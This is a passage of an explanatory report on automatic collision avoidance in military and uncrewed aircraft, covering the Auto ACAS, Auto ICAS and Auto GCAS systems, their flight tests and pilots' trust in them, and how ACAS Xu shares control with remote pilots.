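The version that Turner and colleagues describe starts by locating the other aircraft. Fighters with Auto ACAS exchange their positions and planned escapes over a data link, a radio connection between their computers. The algorithm uses this information first. If it is missing, the algorithm uses position reports from the training pods that fighters carry to record practice combat, and then its own aircraft's radar. It discards messages that are too old. Radar tracks carry no identification number, so the algorithm also has to check whether each one is a new aircraft or one it is already tracking.

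An aircraft without Auto ACAS sends no planned path, so the algorithm must predict one. If only the aircraft's velocity is available, the algorithm extends the path in a straight line. If the data include acceleration and the aircraft is turning hard, it predicts a turn of constant radius. It treats a very slow aircraft as out of control and predicts it will fall like a thrown object. The algorithm gives all these predictions a wider margin of error because the other pilot's intentions are unknown.

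The algorithm then scores each aircraft by its distance and closing speed, and keeps the three with the highest scores. If an aircraft is moving away, only its distance counts.

Pilots in formation may fly very close together for long periods, so the algorithm blocks activation if another aircraft is inside a small zone around the pilot's aircraft, or is slightly farther away but closing slowly. Once the aircraft are in formation, these limits widen a little so that small movements do not keep switching the protection on and off. The system therefore does not protect a pilot who drifts into another aircraft in close formation.

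Next, the algorithm predicts the ownship's path for the coming 4.5 seconds, assuming that an escape begins at once. According to Swihart and colleagues, it predicts the escape instead of the path the pilot is flying because the escape is much easier to predict: a pilot can change course at any moment, but the computer always flies a given escape in the same way. The prediction has to run several times in each computing cycle on a single processor, so engineers used a simplified model of the aircraft, adjusted it to match a detailed one and had it estimate its own error.

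There are nine possible manoeuvres. Seven combine a roll with a 5 g pull, in which the wings produce five times their normal lift. The roll can be zero, or 30, 60 or 90 degrees to either side of the current bank angle. The eighth is a bunt, which pushes the nose down at −0.5 g. In the ninth, the aircraft continues the turn, climb or dive the pilot was already flying.

The algorithm first removes any manoeuvres that do not suit the situation or that pilots would find strange. In a nearly head-on encounter, for example, it removes left turns so that both aircraft turn right, in line with the rules of the air. Four candidates might then remain. To save time, the algorithm compares only three manoeuvres at once, the best one found so far and two alternatives, so it works through the candidates two at a time.

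Each aircraft sends its three predicted paths to the others. The data link cannot carry every point, so the aircraft sends four positions on each path plus the velocities at the start and end, and the receiving computer fills in the rest.

If each aircraft has three possible escapes, two aircraft have 9 combinations and four have 81. The algorithm calculates how close each pair of aircraft would come in every combination, allowing for uncertainty. Four aircraft make six pairs, so it may have to compare nearly 500 distances. It uses these distances to score each combination and chooses the one with the best score.

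Every aircraft with Auto ACAS does its own calculation, and the algorithms then check that their answers do not conflict, whereas with TCAS II one aircraft leads.

If each aircraft reconsidered its choice in every computing cycle, delays in the data link could lead one to switch to a new manoeuvre just as another was adapting to the old one. The designers therefore let the algorithm change its choice only at intervals. In between, it keeps the same three manoeuvres but continues to update and share the predicted paths.

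### The moment of takeover

The automation has to take over while an escape can still work, and that moment depends on closing speed as well as distance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. A wingman who is slightly farther away but closing very fast still meets that rule, even though no manoeuvre can prevent a violation.

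Auto ACAS uses the predicted escape paths to find that moment. Each prediction becomes less certain the farther ahead it goes, so the space the aircraft might occupy widens into a cone. Auto ACAS starts the escape when the cones of two approaching aircraft touch, because both aircraft could then be in the same place at the same time. If it waited any longer, the prediction errors could be large enough to cause a collision even if both aircraft manoeuvred.

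If the cones already overlap, Auto ACAS does not manoeuvre. An overlap may mean that the aircraft have chosen a bad combination of escapes, in which case a 5 g pull might cause a collision. Here the "do no harm" requirement takes priority over collision prevention. This could leave a gap in protection, for example if a pilot turned towards another aircraft so suddenly that the cones overlapped before the system acted.

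During an escape, the aircraft keep broadcasting their paths so that others can avoid them. Auto ACAS gives control back to the pilot once the aircraft are moving apart fast enough. The manoeuvre lasts at most 4.5 seconds.

### How far a 5 g pull moves an aircraft

A simple calculation shows how late the automation can start its manoeuvre. An acceleration of 5 g is about 161 feet per second squared, and the distance moved is half the acceleration times the square of the time. The table assumes that the aircraft has already banked 90 degrees and reaches 5 g immediately.

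| Time after the pull begins | Sideways movement of one aircraft | Added separation if both turn away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 80 feet | 160 feet |
| 2 seconds | 320 feet | 640 feet |
| 3 seconds | 720 feet | 1,450 feet |

The real distances are smaller because the aircraft needs time to roll and to build up to 5 g. The 2003 version rolled piloted fighters at 60 degrees per second, so a 60-degree roll took one second. If the pull began only after the roll, the aircraft would have moved about 320 feet after three seconds instead of 720. A pull straight up from level flight also works against gravity, which reduces each figure for one aircraft by a fifth.

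Even a short delay therefore greatly reduces how far the aircraft can move before a collision. If a collision is two seconds away and the automation pulls 5 g at once, the aircraft moves up to 320 feet. If a pilot takes one second to react, only one second is left and the aircraft moves 80 feet. An airliner responding to an RA accelerates at only about 0.25 g, which is one reason TCAS II has to give its instructions so early.

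### The 2003 tests

The United States and Sweden developed the first version of Auto ACAS together. Boeing and Saab designed the algorithm, and Lockheed Martin installed it in an F-16. In the early flights, the test aircraft avoided a virtual fighter. A simulator on the ground sent this fighter's position to Auto ACAS over the data link.

On 7 August 2003, two real F-16s tested Auto ACAS against each other for the first time. One was VISTA, a research aircraft that can imitate the handling of other types. Researchers still use it to test automatic safety limits, as in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). The U.S. Air Force reported that Auto ACAS activated on every approach and separated the aircraft without pilot action. The engineers had set a large miss distance for safety.

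The results for the whole programme were more mixed. Flight International reported that 343 of 586 attempted simulated collision runs succeeded, over 72 flight hours. The success rate was 59% against a virtual aircraft and 38% with two real aircraft.

The same article reported that the system always prevented a collision, mostly with about 100 feet to spare, although the pilots wanted at least 200 feet. An unsuccessful run may therefore have been one in which the aircraft passed too close, the data link failed or the pilots did not achieve the planned approach. The 38% may also come from a small sample, because the overall success rate of 58.5% was almost the same as the rate for virtual aircraft. If all the percentages measure the same thing, fewer than about 30 of the 586 runs involved two real aircraft.

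Turner and colleagues later judged that the first version had met its basic aim, but with only satisfactory results. The data link sometimes failed, pilots did not always find the manoeuvres acceptable, and the algorithm could not cope when the aircraft changed direction very quickly, all of which are serious weaknesses in a system meant for dogfights.

When the automation returned control, the aircraft was sometimes upside down or had its nose 30 to 40 degrees below the horizon, according to Flight International. The test team recommended that an operational system first bring the aircraft to a safer, more level position. This would keep control from the pilot for longer, but the designers wanted to return it as soon as the aircraft began to move apart. The 2012 algorithm still ended the manoeuvre when the aircraft separated, and Turner and colleagues do not mention a levelling step.

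### Testing the redesigned system

For the new version, engineers planned to rely heavily on six linked simulators. Two had cockpits inside large domes, so pilots could see the other aircraft during close manoeuvres. The simulators could reproduce collisions that would be too dangerous to set up in the air. Flight tests would then repeat some of the runs to check that the simulators were accurate.

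In early 2013, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew five missions with VISTA and another F-16. The other F-16 held its course while VISTA approached it, and Auto ACAS performed 29 automatic avoidance manoeuvres. Mowry reports that this was the first time the new algorithm had physically steered an aircraft away from a collision. The aircraft kept a 500-foot safety bubble and some difference in altitude, so the pilots never depended on Auto ACAS for their safety.

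The students were impressed by how well Auto ACAS avoided collisions, but they did not all agree that it did what an average pilot would have done. A correct but strange manoeuvre may still make pilots want to turn the system off. The students also tested formation flying, but with the system disconnected from the flight controls so that it could only record when it would have acted.

The Air Force Test Center then ran a larger flight test in the summer of 2014, which MilitaryLeak's *Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS)* (2018) describes as successful. Aviation Week's *Auto ACAS F-16 Training Day* describes a 1.7-hour flight that year in which a journalist tried the system in an F-16 with a test pilot.

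### Avoiding an aircraft and a mountain at once

Avoiding another aircraft can send a fighter towards the ground. The next step was therefore to combine Auto ACAS with Auto GCAS, which had entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and had already saved several pilots. The combined system is called the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS).

Auto ICAS gives priority to avoiding the ground. According to an Aviation Week report reproduced in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *aw vil fly noen gang kunne fly seg selv* (2016), the air-to-air part also accounts for terrain and should never choose an escape that would require the ground system to step in.

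The main flight tests began in May 2016, and Lockheed Martin planned about 110 flights in two phases. One early flight was against a NASA F-15, which the F-16 tracked with its radar. Radar allows Auto ACAS to avoid an aircraft that does not have the system. But only the equipped aircraft then manoeuvres, so the manoeuvre adds less separation and the other aircraft's path is less certain.

The journalist Guy Norris flew in one of two F-16s during a 2017 test and described it in *Inside View*. Grams Luftfartsblogg's *acas for jagerfly veldig informativt* (2017) reproduces the report. For safety, the pilots kept the aircraft at different altitudes while the software treated them as being at the same altitude. In one run, Norris's aircraft closed on the other from behind at 90 knots. Auto ICAS pushed the nose of Norris's aircraft down and pulled the other aircraft up.

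In a harder test, the two F-16s flew head-on into a gap between two mountains. Auto ICAS turned Norris's aircraft right, toward a peak, and flew it between the peak and the other F-16. The pilots also tested a head-on encounter at Mach 1.2 each, a closing speed of roughly 2,400 feet per second. Without the altitude difference, the aircraft would have passed 352 feet apart, within the designers' 500-foot limit, even though they were almost a mile apart two seconds before they met.

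Auto ICAS did not always manoeuvre both aircraft. In one crossing encounter, it detected a conflict and activated, but neither aircraft manoeuvred because both had entered what Norris calls "exclusion zones". In two repeats, only the other F-16 manoeuvred. Norris does not explain the zones, but they seem to serve the same purpose as the formation and overlap rules, which block a manoeuvre that might be unnecessary or unsafe.

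The pilots then checked for nuisance activations. They disconnected the automatic manoeuvre but left on a tone that would sound whenever the system would have taken control. During a series of practice gun attacks, Norris's pilot, Jameel Janjua, deliberately followed the other F-16 too closely through a hard turn and came within 375 feet of it, but the tone never sounded. Janjua considered these tests as important as the collision runs, because the system would be no good if someone turned it off.

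The result suggests that Auto ICAS can distinguish a close pass from a collision. But it comes from a few attacks by expert test pilots, who were making mistakes on purpose and knew how close they could safely get. A fleet of fighters would fly many thousands of such attacks, so even rare nuisance activations would affect many pilots.

### The missing data link

Auto ICAS has not entered service, although its developers consider it ready. Wetsig's Air Force Research Laboratory article, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, attributes this to a single technical gap, the F-16's lack of an operationally suitable data link that is both fast enough and encrypted. The training pod's link was good enough for the tests, but technical and logistical problems ruled it out for regular use. A planned pod upgrade would have added encryption and worked with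 the F-35, but it had been delayed by August 2016.

The speed of the link matters because positions go out of date quickly. In The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025), Kevin Price, a programme manager at the laboratory, says the system needs at least 20 position updates per second and ideally 40. At 20 updates per second, two fighters meeting head-on at 450 knots each get 76 feet closer between updates. At one update per second, the rate at which TCAS II interrogates other aircraft, they would get about 1,500 feet closer, and either could move 80 feet off its expected path by pulling 5 g.

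A slow link would therefore make the system more likely to interfere, which its second requirement forbids. The algorithm would have to widen its cones to allow for older information, and wider cones touch sooner. Auto ACAS would then take control in encounters that pilots could still have handled themselves.

Swihart and colleagues partly foresaw the problem in 2003. They wrote that they had chosen a data link for its cost and availability, not its performance, and warned that it would break down with large groups of aircraft because each has to exchange information with all the others. They thought sensors might work better, since a sensor can detect an aircraft that transmits nothing. But a fighter would need sensors covering every direction, whereas a data link gives all-round protection and lets both aircraft plan their escapes together.

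Auto GCAS avoids this difficulty because the ground does not move. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map, so it works even if no other aircraft has it. Auto ACAS gives its full benefit only when both aircraft have it and are connected.

The F-16 also had no official requirement for Auto ICAS, according to Lockheed Martin's programme manager, quoted in Norris's undated article *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16*. Without one, it is harder to justify paying for a new data link.

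Estimates of the benefit vary. In 2017, the developers predicted that Auto ICAS would save 57 aircraft and 40 pilots by 2040 if fitted to the F-16 and F-35 fleets. Wetsig later gave figures of 18 aircraft and eight pilots for the same two aircraft types. The earlier estimate probably includes ground collisions, many of which Auto GCAS can already prevent. If so, the lower estimate better reflects what mid-air collision avoidance would add.

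### The F-35 and civil aircraft

Norris reports in *U.S., UK Link Up For F-35 All-Aspect Collision Protection* that the United States and the United Kingdom began a joint programme to develop Auto ICAS for the F-35. They planned flight tests for the summer of 2022. Price warned beforehand that the F-35 would probably have the same data-link problem as the F-16.

By July 2025, the two countries were testing a related system called Collision Avoidance Manual Deconfliction (CAMD) on F-35s at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Trimble, in *F-35 Testing Tech To Prevent Military Midairs With Airliners*, says it is meant to prevent collisions between military and civil aircraft. Price told reporters that the UK had joined to reduce the risk of an F-35 hitting an airliner. Auto ACAS cannot coordinate an escape with an airliner because they share no data link, and the CAMD team had not yet said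 how it would solve this.

The word "manual" suggests that CAMD would leave the avoidance manoeuvre to the pilot. Advising the pilot makes more sense near an airliner than in a dogfight, because airliners fly predictably and a fighter pilot has no reason to train within 500 feet of one. An earlier warning would rarely interrupt anything important.

The F-35 programme office has left CAMD out of Block 4, the aircraft's current upgrade, and as of July 2025 had set no date for installing it. Price said the office had come close to dropping it altogether. The team would then have lost access to test aircraft and to Lockheed Martin's production staff, so it fought successfully to keep CAMD as an official requirement.

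## Have pilots come to trust automation that takes the controls?

Most F-16 pilots seem to have come to trust Auto GCAS, the system that takes control to stop a fighter from hitting the ground. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019, and by the highest published count it has saved 13 pilots. Researchers who followed F-16 squadrons for three years found that trust was moderate at best in the first year and very high in the third, though they relied mainly on what pilots told them. Pilots will probably be slower to trust a system that avoids other aircraft, because they often fly close together on purpose.

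### How the system decides when to pull up

The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights. Skoog's NASA test briefing, *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, describes how the software scans the map ahead of the aircraft, divides it into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band, which gives a simple side profile of the terrain. The computer also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery starts as soon as this predicted path touches the terrain profile. It continues until the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, and then the pilot regains control.

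Auto GCAS has the same order of priorities as Auto ACAS, with preventing collisions last, so engineers had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots not to resent it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe the flight tests in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety at that moment. As a result of the tests, Auto GCAS acts 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a full-performance recovery would still clear the ground.

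Earlier designs had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to when the system should act. At 450 knots, an aircraft loses about 100 feet in 1.5 seconds in a 5-degree dive, but about 800 feet in a 45-degree dive. A system that acted at a fixed height would either interrupt ordinary low flying or act too late in a steep dive.

Converging chevrons on the head-up display, like those in Auto ACAS, give an alert pilot the chance to pull up before the system does. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, pilots can also override a recovery or switch the system off during a flight. Disoriented pilots can start a recovery with a separate function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System.

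### How many pilots has it saved?

Engineers tested automatic recovery for decades before the Air Force adopted it. Skoog counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries on an earlier research F-16, which the system saved from a real crash in 1995. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure in a later test programme completed in 2010.

Published counts of saves in service disagree. Wetsig gives the most recent clearly dated count, 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's page, also undated, gives the highest count, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. It still describes the F-35's introduction in June 2019 as a future event, yet its count is higher than Wetsig's, so the company probably updated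 the number but not the text. Each count has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one aircraft was a two-seater.

The number may be higher by now. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reported that the service was expanding and upgrading the F-16 system, but gave no count.

Counting a save also means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time. Shapiro reports an Air Force forecast that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16. By Wetsig's count, it had passed that number within six years. The forecast may have been too cautious, or a few of the pilots might have pulled up by themselves. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes does not show which explanation is right, because the figure comes from analysing past accidents, not from results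 in service.

A comparison of crash rates per flying hour before and after 2014 would be stronger evidence. The lack of such figures has already set the programme back once. Shapiro recounts that the Air Force halted it in the 1990s on the basis of accident data. In 2003, the pilot and physician Pete Mapes found that the study he had received gave no flying hours, so no one could calculate a rate from it. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated. His analysis helped revive the programme.

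### A student who could not hear the warning

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practising air combat over the south-western United States with the Arizona Air National Guard. He lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, which drained the blood from his brain, and his F-16 dived from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, radioed "recover" several times from another aircraft.

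Ocho told Thuloweit that he remembered starting to roll and pull, then waking to the word "recover" with the ground approaching fast. He pulled back on the stick, but Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright. Lockheed Martin says his pull added to the force of the automatic recovery. O'Sullivan did not know at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. They worked it out after landing from the head-up display recording.

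The instructor's radio calls served as warnings, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. He could not have responded to an advisory system like TCAS II either. Letting automation take control is therefore much easier to justify here than in an airliner, which has two pilots who are normally awake.

At least one F-16 pilot who lost consciousness after 2014 died in a crash. On 4 April 2018, a pilot with the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, was practising a routine in Nevada. He flew upside down for about 22 seconds, then pulled into a descending half-loop that reached 8.56 g. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that he lost consciousness and made no deliberate control inputs for about five seconds. He began to move the controls roughly one second before the aircraft hit the ground.

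The board named the loss of consciousness as the cause. Its executive summary does not mention Auto GCAS, so the crash is not good evidence that the system failed. Similar confusion has damaged the system's reputation before. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues came across gossip that Auto GCAS did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it.

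### Good for other pilots

Pilots resisted Auto GCAS at first. *Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a set of slides cleared for release in 2017, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite the lives the system could save. One explanation Koltai and colleagues heard in interviews was that some decision makers believed good pilots do not crash, so crashes only weed out the weak. Supporters therefore promoted the system as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

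The study, published in 2014, covered 15 experimental test pilots who had all flown with Auto GCAS. Some said the system would benefit their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. This belief suits fighter pilots, who need great confidence to do the job, but it could lead them to switch the system off. It is also mistaken, because skill does not help a pilot who is unconscious.

Eleven of the 15 pilots drew a graph of how far they trusted the system compared with how capable they thought it was. Most trusted it too little at first, but with experience their trust rose to just below its perceived capability. Although their training teaches them to rely on themselves, most of the 15 were comfortable with a high level of automation, in which the machine does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.

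Lyons and colleagues found that the lack of false alarms mattered most to the test pilots. They also trusted the system more because they had seen it work reliably, the chevrons let them anticipate it, and the 5 g pull-up was the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they would more readily trust a new technology if another pilot presented it, rather than a manager or an engineer.

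These pilots had helped develop the system, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made their answers too positive. A better test was whether ordinary squadron pilots, who had not helped design it, would trust it.

### Three years in the squadrons

From 2015 to 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed operational F-16 pilots. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) reports the first survey, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years.

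| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust | Varied widely; moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high among all groups |
| What raised it | An early save, the chevrons, respect for the test pilots | Video of a student's save, better knowledge of the system | Well-known saves, training, direct experience |
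| What lowered it | Early errors, confusion about how it worked | A new kind of nuisance activation | The same nuisance problem, with a fix on the way |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS and heard both good and bad stories about it. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions one of the good ones, the first credited save, over Syria. Early errors caused uncertainty, and Lyons reports that it mattered whether pilots received a technical explanation of what had gone wrong.

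Some squadrons flew with the system off. Others turned it off for formation flying or for battle damage checks, in which one pilot inspects another's aircraft from close by. They may have feared that a sudden pull-up would cause a collision with a nearby aircraft.

The turning point came in the second year, with a video of the system saving a student, almost certainly Ocho. By the third year the video was famous, and the system had also saved an instructor, which made it harder to believe that only weak pilots needed help. Squadrons had meanwhile told pilots to use the pilot-activated recovery in training, which let them feel the manoeuvre when they expected it and were in no danger.

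The new nuisance activations did not reverse the trend. According to Lyons, this was because pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over the system. Pilots can apparently tolerate some nuisance activations if they know the cause, although avoiding false alarms had been the test pilots' first concern.

### What the pilots' answers can show

The rise in trust is probably real. Pilots criticised the system in the first year, so they were not just telling the Air Force's researchers what they wanted to hear. Their opinions also changed after events they could describe.

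The size of the rise is less certain. The number of survey responses fell from 142 to 77, and if sceptical pilots were more likely to stop responding, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. The saves, the training and the pilots' knowledge of the system also changed, so the study cannot separate their effects. About two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced an activation, so their trust must have come largely from training and other people's stories, including a video of the system at its best.

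Pilots' stated trust may also differ from what they do in the cockpit. Airbus could count how often airline crews kept the autopilot on during an RA. A similar measure for Auto GCAS would be how often F-16 pilots switch it off, and on which missions, but Lyons doesn't report this.

Pilots can also trust automation too much. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said it already made him more comfortable flying lower. Some worried that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. Test pilots working on development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those testing the system for operational use wanted them on.

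By the third year, squadrons had made the chevrons part of strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire at a target on the ground. This may make strafing safer by giving pilots a clear cue to pull up. But pilots who wait for the cue instead of judging their height themselves are using their last layer of protection as an ordinary instrument. Koltai and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help distinguish between these two possibilities, in which some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, and researchers would compare how low they went.

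### Would pilots trust it near another aircraft?

Auto GCAS has made pilots familiar with the idea of an automatic takeover, which should help them accept Auto ACAS. But they have better reasons to doubt a system that avoids other aircraft. The other fighter's pilot may be about to avoid the collision anyway. Auto ACAS may also fly a manoeuvre that the pilot does not expect, whereas Auto GCAS flies the same pull-up every time.

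Saves from mid-air collisions would also be less convincing than saves from ground collisions. Hardly anyone doubts that an unconscious pilot would have crashed if the automation had not pulled the aircraft out of a dive. But after two fighters turn away from each other at the last moment, both pilots may believe they had the situation under control, and the recording may not prove them wrong. There would probably be fewer saves, too, since Wetsig reports that ground collisions account for roughly half of F-16 losses and mid-air collisions for about a quarter.

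A pilot who switched off Auto ACAS would give up protection for their own aircraft, as with Auto GCAS, but would also leave the other aircraft to avoid a collision alone. Each pilot would therefore have to trust other pilots to leave Auto ACAS on.

Researchers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots what would be the biggest barrier to trusting Auto ACAS. Many worried that it would interfere when they wanted to be close to another aircraft, such as in air combat training or during a battle damage check. Some feared that it would steer them into a third aircraft in close formation, or put them at a disadvantage in combat. They also doubted the data links. Pilots still saw value in it as a last resort if it proved reliable and rarely interfered.

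After the interviews, an expert showed most of the pilots a video of Auto ACAS avoiding a collision in a fast, close pass, and their trust seemed to rise almost at once. This is encouraging, but one successful escape does not show how often the system would interfere when pilots did not need it.

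## Who avoids the collision when the pilot is on the ground?

The remote pilot is responsible for avoiding a collision during most of an encounter. US standards leave early avoidance to the pilot but give aircraft the option of flying a last-moment resolution advisory (RA) automatically, which the pilot can override. In simulators, automation cut the response time by about one second for pilots with good controls and about seven seconds for those with clumsy controls. Automation matters most when the radio link fails, because the pilot can then do nothing.

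### What replaces the view from the cockpit

US flight rules require pilots to look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them. A pilot in a ground station cannot do this, and Bleakley and Sunil write in *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities* that video from the aircraft is not good enough to replace the view from a cockpit. According to GlobalSpec, some operators therefore use chase planes or ground observers, while others fly in reserved airspace.

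The radio link also adds a delay. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) reports that the round trip from the aircraft to the pilot and back can take between 0.2 and 10 seconds. TCAS II allows a pilot only five seconds to respond. In 2011 the FAA ruled that TCAS II alone was unacceptable for uncrewed aircraft, partly because of such delays and partly because these aircraft fly differently from airliners.

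When the pilot is on the ground, detect and avoid (DAA) equipment looks for other aircraft. In the system that Bleakley and Sunil tested, ADS-B In picks up aircraft as far as 100 miles away, and transponder interrogation reaches about 40 miles. Aircraft that transmit nothing, such as some gliders, show up only on the radar, which has to reach about six miles. At a closing speed of 300 knots, that gives little more than a minute's notice. The radar also has a blind area behind the aircraft and works poorly near the ground, where echoes from the terrain hide other aircraft. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) points out that sensors of this kind are hard to fit on small drones.

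### Staying well clear and avoiding a collision

The rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other traffic, which a pilot on board judges by eye. A computer needs numbers, so the FAA and a scientific panel defined a zone around the aircraft. Away from airports, an uncrewed aircraft is no longer well clear when three things are true at once: the intruder is within 450 feet vertically, the aircraft are due to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and the modified time, a measure that TCAS II also uses, is 35 seconds or less.

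DAA equipment first helps the remote pilot stay outside this zone. If that fails, a collision avoidance system such as TCAS II or ACAS Xu issues an RA. The times in the table are for ACAS X and come from *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, by Smith, Rorie and colleagues.

| | Staying well clear | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | About 90 seconds before closest approach | About 30 seconds before closest approach |
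| Guidance | Headings and vertical speeds to avoid; the pilot chooses the manoeuvre | A particular manoeuvre |
| Air traffic control | The pilot asks for clearance first, if there is time | The manoeuvre needs no clearance |
| Who flies it | The remote pilot | The remote pilot, or the aircraft if it has automatic RAs |

Early avoidance can prevent most resolution advisories (RAs). In *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, Rorie and Fern had ten pilots fly a simulated drone from a ground station. When the pilots had the full warning time, they lost well clear with the main intruder in only two of 320 encounters, and only one encounter led to an RA.

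However, early avoidance also means two people may try to solve the same conflict. Bleakley and Sunil ran simulations with professional controllers in the airspace around Rotterdam. The remote pilots noticed conflicts about as early as the controllers, and sometimes earlier. Without good coordination, the pilot and the controller could choose manoeuvres that work against each other.

### Turns as well as climbs

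Three versions of ACAS X serve aircraft other than airliners: Xu for large drones, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters and air taxis. All three use cost tables, like the airliner version, but can also advise turns. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) report in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* that ACAS Xu has separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, which together take up 5 gigabytes.

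A resolution advisory (RA) from ACAS Xu can be a climb or descent, a turn, or both at once (a blended RA). A turn RA gives the pilot a direction to aim for and assumes a turn of 3 degrees per second. The usual climb rate is 1,000 feet per minute, rather than the 1,500 used for airliners, because many drones climb slowly.

Turning moves an aircraft out of the way sooner at higher speeds. An aircraft flying at 120 knots and turning at 3 degrees per second needs about ten seconds to move 500 feet sideways, the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). At 240 knots, the same turn rate takes about seven seconds. An aircraft that starts level and climbs at 1,000 feet per minute also needs about seven seconds to gain 100 feet, the vertical limit, including two seconds to reach that rate. Slow aircraft therefore gain less from turning than from climbing, unless they climb very poorly.

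An airliner that meets a drone will still respond by climbing or descending. Londner (2015), in *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories*, stresses that the drone's system has to work safely alongside these vertical resolution advisories (RAs). ACAS Xu coordinates its RAs with the other aircraft, but it does not coordinate the earlier guidance it gives for staying well clear.

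ACAS Xr has one mode for pilots on board, which resembles TCAS II, and another for remote pilots, which adds the well-clear alerts. Near an airport, the remote-pilot mode uses a smaller zone, 1,500 feet horizontally, and gives no early alerts. It also gives no turn RAs there, because a large turn on final approach would disrupt the other traffic.

### Three possible rules

Designers can divide control of the last-moment manoeuvre between the remote pilot and the aircraft in three ways. The pilot can fly every resolution advisory. The aircraft can propose the manoeuvre and fly it unless the pilot objects within a few seconds, which is called management by exception. Or the aircraft can always fly the manoeuvre immediately.

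DO-365B, a US standard for DAA equipment from 2020, allows the first arrangement and a milder form of the third. Smith and colleagues report that the standard makes automatic RAs optional and assumes the pilot flies all well-clear manoeuvres by hand. Stroeve and colleagues add that the remote pilot may override an automatic RA.

If the link fails, nobody can fly the well-clear manoeuvre, which is the early layer of protection. The only protection left is an automatic RA, if the aircraft has that option. Bleakley and Sunil tested a drone that flew TCAS II RAs automatically after losing its link. But TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, so a drone like this would not avoid a glider without one, even if its radar had detected the glider. ACAS Xu can issue RAs against aircraft detected only by radar, which makes it much better suited to flying without a link.

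### How much time does automation save?

Kenny and Fern compared all three arrangements in an early NASA simulation, reported in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*. Six licensed pilots, none of whom had flown drones, each flew four 45-minute missions in the busy airspace around Los Angeles. They had to follow a route, talk to controllers and respond to RAs from TCAS II.

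| How the drone responded to an RA | Average response time | RAs followed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot clicked on a waypoint and typed a new altitude | 10.8 seconds | 74% |
| The pilot used a quick altitude control | 12.2 seconds | 64% |
| The aircraft acted unless the pilot objected within five seconds | 3.5 seconds | 90% |
| The aircraft always acted | Not measured | Not measured |

Management by exception was much faster than either manual method, and a pilot who does nothing still complies, as with the Airbus function AP/FD TCAS. Kenny and Fern prefer it to full automation, partly because they say it produced a lower workload, but the ratings they report do not support this. Pilots rated time pressure at 4.4 out of 10 with management by exception and 3.9 with full automation, and they rated physical effort almost the same for both.

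The manual response times also reflect the controls as much as the pilots. In a later NASA simulation of ACAS Xu, remote pilots took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond to an RA, although some took more than ten. A better control station can therefore remove much of the delay without automation, but not the delay in the link, which Kenny and Fern put at up to two seconds by satellite.

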